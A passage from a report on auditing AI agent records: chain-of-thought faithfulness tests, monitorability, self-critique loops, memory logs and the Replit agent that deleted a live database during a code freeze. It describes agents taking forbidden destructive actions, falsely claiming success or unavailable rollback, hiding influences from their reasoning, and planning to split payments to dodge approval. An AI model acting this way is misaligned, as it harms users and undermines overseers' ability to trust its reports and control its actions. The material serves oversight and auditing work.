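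The assumption is hard to check, because researchers normally don't know the true cause of a model's answer. They can get around this by planting a cause themselves. Chen and colleagues did so in 2025 with two models and six kinds of hint, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same method to 12 open-weight models. It works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Say it picks B.
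2. The researcher chooses one of the wrong answers at random as the target, say C.
3. The model gets the same question again, with a hint that points to C.
4. If the model now picks C, the run counts as influenced. If it stays with B or moves to another answer, the run drops out of the score.
5. For each influenced run, a classifier decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is then

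faithfulness rate = influenced runs that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced runs

Young used 498 questions and made 35,856 runs with hints. Hints in the form of text influenced 10,276 of them, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. (The sixth hint, which moved the target to position A, rarely changed an answer, and the overall rate leaves it out.)

There were two ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. In the first, a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second began with a search for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match. Only the remaining cases went to a panel of three other models, which voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The results differ a great deal:

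| Hint | What the model reads | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose the target in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the target is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list the target as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects the target | 77.7% | 80.6% |
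| Unethical information | Someone got the target from an answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, and most open about breaking rules. This holds for the single judge, but by the second method, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. The two methods probably disagree about the same text because the reasoning almost always mentions the professor but often argues for the answer on other grounds. A mention is enough for someone searching logs for suspicious runs, but someone who wants to explain the answer needs to know whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and the classifiers disagree about that.

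The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models:

| Model | Single judge (rank) | Phrase search and panel (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% (7th) | 98.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% (1st) | 97.6% (2nd) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% (5th) | 94.8% (4th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% (2nd) | 94.7% (5th) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% (6th) | 91.2% (6th) |
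| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% (10th) | 80.2% (7th) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% (8th) | 75.1% (8th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% (3rd) | 71.9% (9th) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% (9th) | 67.4% (10th) |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% (11th) | 66.5% (11th) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% (12th) | 37.1% (12th) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, and the study has no human labels to settle which is right. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, or very roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median chain of thought from OLMo-3-7B-Think had 3,818 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

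Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates. Young reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of influenced runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on more than the model, so an auditor shouldn't apply a published rate to an agent with different inputs.

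Whether a model acknowledges an influence in its reasoning seems to depend more on the kind of influence than on the size of the model. Young found almost no relation between faithfulness and the number of parameters used per token. He also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This result is awkward for readers of agent logs, because most of what steers an agent, including a stored note like m-31, looks helpful.

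Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply, using keywords alone. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for an explanation, so Young's interpretation that models systematically suppress the information is too strong. Either way, a deployer who logs only replies will miss most of these mentions.

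### Objections to the hint test

A model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of them correctly the second time, according to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. In a test whose hints point to the right answer, each of those 16 would look like a run in which the model used the hint and concealed it. Young's design reduces this problem by hinting at wrong answers and removing most of the randomness from the model's output, but the formula doesn't correct for what remains.

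It is also hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is faithful when a misleading cue doesn't change its answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite such a cue in 67–76% of cases, and in many of these they didn't mention the cue. Earlier work had treated every case with an unchanged answer as faithful, but a model arguably should mention a cue that made it hesitate, even if it needn't mention one that had no effect.

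Other tests don't use hints. One changes the chain of thought, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that text. Another test asks contradictory questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and then whether B is longer than A. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably produced at least one argument to fit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard questions and found that reasoning models did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

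### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR's main objection is that these tests set the bar in the wrong place. A hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" is so simple that the model can use it without writing anything down. Planning a fraud or a sabotage is much harder, and METR expects that models will mostly need the chain of thought for it, in the way that a person needs paper for a long calculation. The experiment therefore used clues of varying difficulty:

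1. The researchers collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are almost impossible to guess. For each model, they kept only those that it failed in all ten attempts.
2. They wrote 131 clues that each point to an answer. Some stated it outright, and others required a calculation or a puzzle.
3. They measured how well each model could work out a clue when it had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.
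4. They gave the model a problem and a clue together. A correct answer then meant, almost certainly, that the model had used the clue.

METR distinguishes strict faithfulness, where the model acknowledges the clue, from a relaxed form, where it may instead show every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and wonders what 16 plus 7 is, then answers 23. This fails the strict test because the dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows the major steps, which anyone who knows the clue could follow.

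Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labeling errors. On easy clues, however, many chains of thought were unfaithful.

METR also built a detector using another model, OpenAI's o3. It was given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but wasn't told whether there had been a clue, which makes it more relevant to reading logs. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for the easiest clues, it caught about 99% on average. Presumably a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no working leads to it, whatever the model writes about where the answer came from.

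These rates are high, but the detector would still raise many false alarms if hidden misconduct were rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 runs involve hidden misconduct and the detector performs as well as it did in the experiment. It would flag about 99 of those 100 runs and about 3,800 runs without misconduct, so only about one alert in forty would be correct. The detector is therefore accurate enough for choosing which runs a person should read, but not for blocking an agent automatically or accusing anyone.

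The setting was also artificial. Models usually ignored the clues, so the researchers had to forcefully instruct the models to use them, which may have made the models mention them more often. Runs with and without clues had different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours trying to prompt the models to hide their use of clues, but couldn't get such runs past the detector. They used only prompting, however, and METR says this can't show that the models are unable to hide their reasoning.

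The design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, supports METR's argument. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, with information moving from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layers can return to the first only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. For now, humans can usually understand that text, because the models learned to write from human language.

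Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which is a habit of writing down reasoning even when the model doesn't need to. A propensity also helps an overseer, but less reliably, because it could disappear in the next version of the model. Run 58 is an example of propensity. Paying a debt described in a note doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the model could have done it without writing e3, or could have written something else.

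### Monitorability

Many readers of logs don't need complete faithfulness. An incident responder wants to know whether the agent was following an outsider's instructions, and can often tell from a chain of thought that omits much of what went on in the network. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the available records. The chain of thought about the dream is unfaithful but easy to monitor. A chain of thought can also be hard to monitor even though everything in it is true, because it leaves out the one factor that mattered.

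*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the condition that whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the chain of thought in a form the monitor can read. The study proposes measuring this by what a human reader can follow, which gives a lower bound because an automated monitor might understand text that a person can't. It treats separately the failure in which a model plans something safe and then does something harmful. To catch that, a reader of logs has to compare the reasoning with the tool calls, such as the payment announced in e3 with the one made in e4.

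A model's reasoning can reveal things that its actions alone do not. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The transfer would look like any other in a tool log, and only the stated reason connects it to the hostile web page and suggests where to search next. They therefore argue that a monitor with access to the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions, though they give no figures for the difference. They are also unsure how much of the benefit exists because models need to write out their reasoning, and how much because they do so out of a habit that future models may drop.

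Monitorability depends on how developers build and train a model. Training that rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. New designs could have a larger effect. Korbak and colleagues describe experimental models that reason for several steps in a "latent space", passing arrays of numbers between steps instead of words. Such a model might put none of its thoughts into text, leaving nothing to summarise in its log. Gemini's image-based thoughts are a milder case, since a step can influence the answer without leaving any text.

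Most of the public evidence also comes from models whose raw reasoning outsiders can read. Young's twelve models are all open-weight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning. With current hosted models, an outside researcher who ran the hint test would see only a summary of the reasoning, and if the hint was missing, either the model or the summariser could have left it out.

### What a reasoning record supports

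Reasoning records are most useful as leads. A developer can follow the mention of a debt in sentence e3 to note m-31, and from there to run 41, where the first refund took place. This works even if e3 is a summary or not quite the real explanation, because the developer can check each step against other records and rerun the case without the note. A misleading entry wastes some of the developer's time, but it doesn't have to end up in the conclusion.

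Records of reasoning are also good evidence of stated intent. Suppose an entry reads "A refund of $80 needs approval, so I'll split it into two of $40", and two such payments follow. An auditor could fairly report that the agent's reasoning contained a plan to avoid the approval rule and that its actions matched the plan. The report should specify whether the text was raw or a summary, and the auditor should request the raw text if the provider still has it. The auditor can leave open whether the model "wanted" to avoid the rule in some deeper sense.

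The absence of a motive from the text is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular influence affected a decision, and assumes that the model mentions such influences 70% of the time, about the average in Young's study, and never mentions one that had no effect. If the reasoning doesn't mention the influence, the probability that it affected the decision falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. With a detector as good as METR's, the probability would fall below 1%, but only for behaviour that resembles METR's tests, and only if the auditor has the full chain of thought.

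An auditor should be similarly careful when checking whether a model followed a rule. If the reasoning never mentions the $50 approval limit, the model may have overlooked it, or may have taken it into account without writing it down. A model can also quote the rule correctly and then break it. Only the permission records and tool calls show whether it complied.

Researchers who count the runs in which a model writes about taking a shortcut will miss shortcuts that the model took without comment, and may include some that it considered and rejected. The count can still be useful for comparing conditions if the model version, the display setting and the share of empty entries stay the same. If one of these changes during a study, an apparent trend may come from the records rather than from the model's behavior.

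An incident responder can search the reasoning of many runs for phrases from a hostile web page or email. Each match is a good reason to isolate the agent and check its tool calls. Runs without a match still need checking, especially if the malicious instruction was simple enough to follow without written reasoning. The responder should limit who can read the results, since reasoning may repeat customers' personal data.

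## Records of self-critique

Entry e6 in run 58 is a self-critique that reads "Refund is correct: checked against the account". Like the reasoning in e3, it is text from a model, and its value depends mostly on what the model looked at before writing it. It may at first seem more useful than e3 because it addresses whether the work is right, which is what most readers want to know.

### Four sources of self-critique

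Self-critique can arise in four ways:

- **Second thoughts:** the model reaches an answer in its chain of thought and then re-examines it.
- **Prompted review:** the harness sends a draft back to the same model, asks for criticism and then asks for a revision.
- **Lesson:** after a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and the harness adds this text to the input of the next attempt.
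- **Separate critic:** another model, or a fresh instance of the same one, judges the work from its own input.

For each of these, the log should hold the version judged, the criterion, the evidence consulted, the verdict, and whether anything changed afterwards.

| | Version judged | Criterion | Evidence consulted | Verdict | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second thoughts | The candidate answer and its place in the text | Often unstated | Usually only the text so far | The model keeps or drops the answer | The next candidate answer |
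| Prompted review | The numbered draft | The review prompt | The draft and any tool results in the input | The written feedback | The revised draft |
| Lesson | The whole failed attempt | The test or rule that counted it as a failure | The attempt's transcript and score | The lesson | The actions and score of the next attempt |
| Separate critic | The exact text or files the critic received | The critic's instructions | The critic's input and its own tool calls | Pass, fail or a score, with the critic's model version | Whether the harness blocked, revised or went ahead |

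The version reviewed matters because an agent may keep working after the review, and an approval of draft 2 doesn't cover draft 3. Second thoughts that occur in the agent's reasoning are the hardest to log, because deployers of hosted models get at most a summary of that reasoning.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 shaped how developers build critique into agents. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to revise it. The last two steps repeat up to four times, and the model receives all its earlier drafts and feedback each time.

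Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time, self-critique improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the gains were on tasks such as making a reply more engaging, where many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, so the model could often fix an error that it couldn't find.

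Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added the written lesson. The loop looks like this:

```
memory ← empty
repeat
    attempt ← actor(task, memory)
    score   ← evaluator(attempt)
    if score is a pass, or no attempts are left: stop
    lesson  ← reflect(attempt, score, memory)
    add lesson to memory and keep only the latest 1 to 3
    reset the environment
```

Developers still use this self-critique method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that runs the evaluator after every action and keeps at most three lessons. Memory records cover how agents store such lessons between runs.

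Readers of a Reflexion log need to know which evaluator was used, because a "fail" can mean very different things. For factual questions, Shinn and colleagues compared the agent's answer with the known one. In a simulated household, one version of the evaluator used a simple rule under which the agent wrote a lesson if it got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote its own tests.

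Reflexion needed the tests to improve on GPT-4 alone. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. When the researchers removed the tests but kept the written reflection, it solved 52%, because the agent could not determine when its program was already right and made harmful edits. On one set of Python problems, however, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%).

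A lesson can also help even if its diagnosis is wrong, so a later success doesn't confirm the diagnosis. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, which also has a lamp, then walks to desk 2, which doesn't, and fails. Its lesson is that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, again takes the mug first, turns on the lamp and succeeds. Knowing the lamp's location evidently helped, and the order made no difference.

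### Critique without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the models never revised a right answer. An agent at work can't apply that rule because it doesn't have the correct answer.

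Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a weak first prompt. When the model had to fit a long list of concepts into a text, a clearer first prompt raised the initial score from 53.0 to 81.8, and Self-Refine then lowered it to 75.1.

These models are old, and newer reasoning models re-examine their answers without being prompted to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 runs per model. Another model marked each point in the chain of thought where a candidate answer appeared, and the researchers compared consecutive candidates. More than 90% of the later candidates confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The change in accuracy is a better measure, because confirming a correct answer is not a fault. Everything after the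 first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The phrase "let me double-check" in a reasoning log is therefore weak evidence that the model caught an error.

Part of the difficulty may be that the model is judging its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

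blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without long reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

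Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the chains of thought of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them. Both results can hold, since a model can correct many of its own errors and still correct more of other people's. Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Presenting a draft as someone else's work is easy for a developer to try, but it is unlikely to uncover most of the mistakes.

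### Agents that can run checks

An agent with tools can do more than reread its answer. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models that worked through a command line, on 89 tasks with three runs each. Their method shows what a log has to contain for anyone to measure self-critique:

1. Three language models read each transcript and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution.
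2. They classified the agent's first round of checks on that solution as exposing an error, exposing none, or giving no usable result.
3. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment.
4. The official test for the task determined whether the solution was correct at that point, and again at the end of the run.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although the harness didn't include instructions to do so. When they flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But they caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. When they checked and found no errors, the solution was correct just 51.5% of the time.

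| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Correct when checks found no error | Caught errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
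| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, caught a larger share of its wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did, but its passing solutions were much less likely to be correct because it produced so many more wrong ones. Out of 1,000 first solutions from Qwen3.5-9B, about 120 are correct, and 111 of these pass. About 266 of the 880 wrong ones also pass, so only 111 of the 377 passing solutions are correct. To judge how far to trust "all checks passed", an auditor therefore needs the agent's usual error rate as well as the quality of its checks.

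The study counted a successful check as a pass even if the check was narrow, such as confirming only that a file existed. This probably explains some of the wrong passes. The log should therefore include the criterion, because a reader learns much more about the task from a pass on "the program gives the right output" than from a pass on "the file exists".

Despite these weaknesses, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the end of the run. This is far more than the gain from second thoughts in mathematics, though the tasks differ and the numbers aren't directly comparable. New evidence is a likely reason for the larger gain. In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof. The proof checker rejected its first version with an error at line 13, the agent rewrote that part, and the checker accepted the result. The log of such a run contains the evidence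 for the agent's final claim, and a reader can repeat the check.

### False success and separate critics

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents often don't check whether their actions worked. The study used 9,876 simulated conversations with agents from eight model families. In one failed run, an agent told an airline customer it had refunded $686, but the database had no record of the refund. Such false claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check whether the fix had worked, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason at length that the action should have worked instead of checking.

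Advani's separate critics were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Five models judged the transcripts under several prompts, and the best combination scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Confident closing messages misled them. Giving the critics the full task specification didn't help, so more information is not enough if the critic doesn't compare it with what the agent did.

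*RUIBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots, and claimed to have finished the task in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed runs. A fresh judge that received only the final camera images, which the agents had already seen, identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. Telling them which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs in which they claimed success only from 87.5% to 81.2%, since every action can succeed while the task fails.

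*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compares tasks in which the critic could see the measure of success with tasks in which it could not. When the measure was hidden, a separate judge accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse. When it was visible, the judge never mistook false progress for real progress. In both cases, the agent accepted everything when it judged its own work. Each condition had only three repetitions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

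Together these studies suggest that a critic helps most when its input includes the state of the world after the action, such as an image of the scene or a database record. A log should therefore keep the critic's full input. Without it, nobody can tell whether the critic based a "pass" on the result or on the agent's closing message.

### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers describe how they trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to critique itself. The model first does its task as usual, then receives a message requesting a confession. In the confession, it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it complied with each, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward.

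OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure is a share of all runs, not just those with violations. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of runs, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. Confessions reveal violations but don't prevent them, and training improved their honesty only modestly. Confessions can also be wrong, often because the model is confused about what it did or what the instructions required. The model in run 58 might sincerely report no violations, because its input contained no sign of the first refund.

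### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to Gizmodo, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent described the failure in the chat, and other evidence is available for parts of its account.

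| The agent's account | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It destroyed the production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion | True |
| It acted without permission | Lemkin's code freeze, which Masad acknowledged | Very probably true |
| A rollback was impossible | Replit's documentation, and Lemkin's recovery of the data | False |
| It "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database | Only the chat itself | A command log could show an empty result, but not panic |

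The error about the rollback mattered most, because it could have led Lemkin to give up on the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. The agent was wrong whether Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports, or through the rollback itself, as he says in a post quoted by LatestLY.

Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting, when pushed, to "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent could admit the deletion without knowing how the backups worked, and it may not have looked at the recovery options at all. The admission therefore doesn't show that the rest of its account is accurate, though it could easily make that account more convincing. An incident responder should treat such an account as a list of claims to check, starting with those that affect the repair. Here, that meant trying the rollback or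 asking Replit's engineers. Replit afterwards began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Linking a critique to its evidence

The critique in run 58 has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it claims a check that is missing from the tool log. Suppose the agent had instead requested the list of refunds on order 4471 after the payment, in a call c-8. The two records would compare as follows:

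| Field | e6 as logged | With a real lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Version judged | Not stated, presumably payment R-207 | Call c-7, payment R-207 |
| Criterion | "Correct" | The shop has refunded this order exactly once |
| Evidence | No link | Call c-8, listing R-118 and R-207 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail: two refunds of $80 |
| Change afterwards | None | The agent alerts an employee |

A pass is often wrong even when the agent has run a check, so the verdict alone is of little use to a later reader. Each critique should be stored with links to the evidence it cites, so that readers can re-examine that evidence. A critique that cites none should carry a label such as "no evidence cited".

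The harness should verify the links, because a model can invent a call identifier as easily as it can invent a check. Ordinary code can confirm that the cited call exists, that it returned a result before the model wrote the critique, and that the agent hasn't since changed the thing it judged. It is harder to check whether the evidence supports the verdict. The model might have linked e6 to note m-31, which is real but out of date, or to the payment result e5, which shows that the refund went through but not that the shop owed it. The link at least lets a reader see the mistake, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on the evidence, which is again a question of faithfulness.

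The timing of the critique also matters. Even with the lookup, e6 would have come too late to prevent the payment. For actions that are hard to reverse, the harness should require the check before it executes the call.

### Who benefits, and whether the critique is worth its cost

An auditor can use linked critiques to establish that a required review took place and covered the final version, and that the reviewer had the relevant records. An unlinked "reviewed and approved" shows only that the model produced those words. An incident responder who finds one approval like e6 can search for all other refunds whose critique cites no lookup, and check those against the payment service's list first. Researchers can tell whether an error was missed or was found but not repaired, as long as the log preserves the version judged.

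Developers want to know whether to keep the critique step at all. For that they need an outside check of the work before and after the critique, and the cost of the step:

net benefit = value of errors fixed − cost of correct work spoiled or delayed − cost of running the critique

Suppose the shop tests the step on 1,000 refunds. It stops 12 wrong payments of $80, saving $960. It also delays 30 valid refunds, each costing $5 in employee time. Running it costs 10 cents per refund. The net benefit is $960 − $150 − $100 = $710. If it stopped only two wrong payments, the shop would lose $90. The shop couldn't tell these outcomes apart by counting critiques that "found a problem", because that count includes both wrong payments and valid refunds.

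The developer should also compare the critique with other uses of the same money. When Huang and colleagues had several copies of a GPT-3.5 model debate school mathematics problems, nine responses per problem gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent answers gave 88.2%. Reducing self-critique can also be reasonable. Kang and colleagues stopped their models once plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. For a refund agent, one call to the payment service's list would probably be cheaper than either, and it would have caught the second payment.

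## Records of memory operations

The mistake in run 58 began before the model did any reasoning, when entry e2 put an outdated note into its input. Paying the refund would have been reasonable if the note had been right. Memory records cover this part of a run: what the agent has stored, where the information came from, and which of it the agent later retrieved. They also connect runs with each other, which a single transcript can't do.

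### Where an agent keeps information

A model's input has a size limit, and a new run normally starts without the contents of the last one. Zhou and colleagues describe memory as a way around this. The harness stores information outside the model and fetches what seems relevant, so the model only has to recognise a fact in its input. An agent can have information in four places:

| Place | How long it lasts | Example from the shop |
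|---|---|---|
| Current input | One request to the model | The customer's message and note m-31 |
| Summary after compaction | Usually the rest of the run | A paragraph that replaces the first forty messages of a long complaint |
| Files | Until someone changes or deletes them | A file of refund rules that the agent opens by name |
| Searchable store | Until someone changes or deletes the entry | Thousands of notes like m-31, from which a search picks a few |

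The harness can write a note, retrieve it, update it, merge it with others or delete it. Merging causes the most trouble for a later reader. If a model combines note m-31 with one about the customer's impatience, the result might be "Customer is waiting for an $80 refund", which has no single date or source.

### Two designs

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a memory made of ordinary files. The model can request six operations: view, create, str_replace (which swaps one piece of text for another), insert, delete and rename. The deployer's software carries them out, so the deployer controls both the data and the log. When the tool is on, Anthropic's service also adds an instruction for the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else.

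These requests are tool calls, so a tool log with content capture already includes them. How much they reveal depends on the command:

- A str_replace call contains both the old text and the new text.
- A create call contains only the new text. Anthropic's reference behaviour is to return an error if the file exists, but a deployer may let the call overwrite the file, and then the log lacks the old version.
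- A delete call contains only a path. If the path is a folder, one call removes everything in it.
- A view call may return part of a file, since the tool's description tells the model to expect cuts in files longer than 16,000 characters. The path alone therefore doesn't show that the model received the whole file.

A deployer can close most of these gaps by copying the old file into the log before each change and logging the exact text that each view returns.

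In Anthropic's example, the memory folder contains a file of refund policies. An agent with write access to such a file could change the rules it follows in later runs, perhaps after misunderstanding one customer's case. An auditor would then need the history of both that file and the official policy. For its hosted memory service, Anthropic recommends read-only access to reference material.

Mem0, an open-source memory library, is an example of the searchable kind. In its original design, a model extracts facts from a conversation, compares each with similar notes in the store, and chooses whether to add a note, update one, delete one or change nothing. Suppose the shop had used this method after the payment on 3 March. The model should have updated m-31 with the new fact, "refund paid". If it had added a second note, a later search could have returned either note. If it had chosen "no change",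 the store would have stayed wrong, with no sign that the model had considered the payment.

A memory log should therefore include decisions that change nothing, which a version history may lack. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, an update that leaves a memory unchanged doesn't create a new version.

### Memory in the OpenTelemetry conventions

The older field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, covers retrieval in general. It has fields for the query text and the retrieved documents, with an identifier and a relevance score for each document. It has no separate operations for memory, but Boyu Wang notes that the new repository has added them.

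A draft contribution to OpenTelemetry's code, by nagkumar91 (2026), in *feat*, shows how the operations could apply to Mem0. It wraps six Mem0 methods and gives their spans three names:

| Mem0 methods | Name of the operation |
|---|---|
| search, get_all | search_memory |
| add, update | update_memory |
| delete, delete_all | delete_memory |

An add call appears as an update_memory span, presumably because Mem0 may change an existing note in response. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of these spans how many new notes the agent wrote.

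After reviewers asked for a shorter proposal, five memory fields remained: the store ID, the record ID, the record's content, the query text and the number of results. The last three are opt-in. For the memory read in run 58, the default settings would record that the agent searched a particular store, and perhaps which record came back. Even with all five fields enabled, the log would not include a changed note's old value or the source of its information. The draft dates from February 2026, so the conventions may have changed.

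### What a useful memory log contains

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a fuller record. At each write, the paper would have the harness log who wrote the entry, which pieces of input it came from, how far the agent may rely on it, and whether anything confirmed it. When a model merges entries, the record should also list the entries that the new one replaces. With retrieval added, a full log for run 58 might look like this:

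| Operation | Field | Value in run 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve (e2) | Query | "refund order 4471" |
| | Ranked results | 1. m-31, version 1; 2. m-12, the customer's address |
| | Items that reached the model's input | m-31 only |
| Update (e7) | Old value | "Shop still owes $80 refund on order 4471" |
| | New value | "$80 refund on order 4471 paid 9 March" |
| | Source | Result of call c-7, payment R-207 |
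| | Writer | Refund agent, run 58 |

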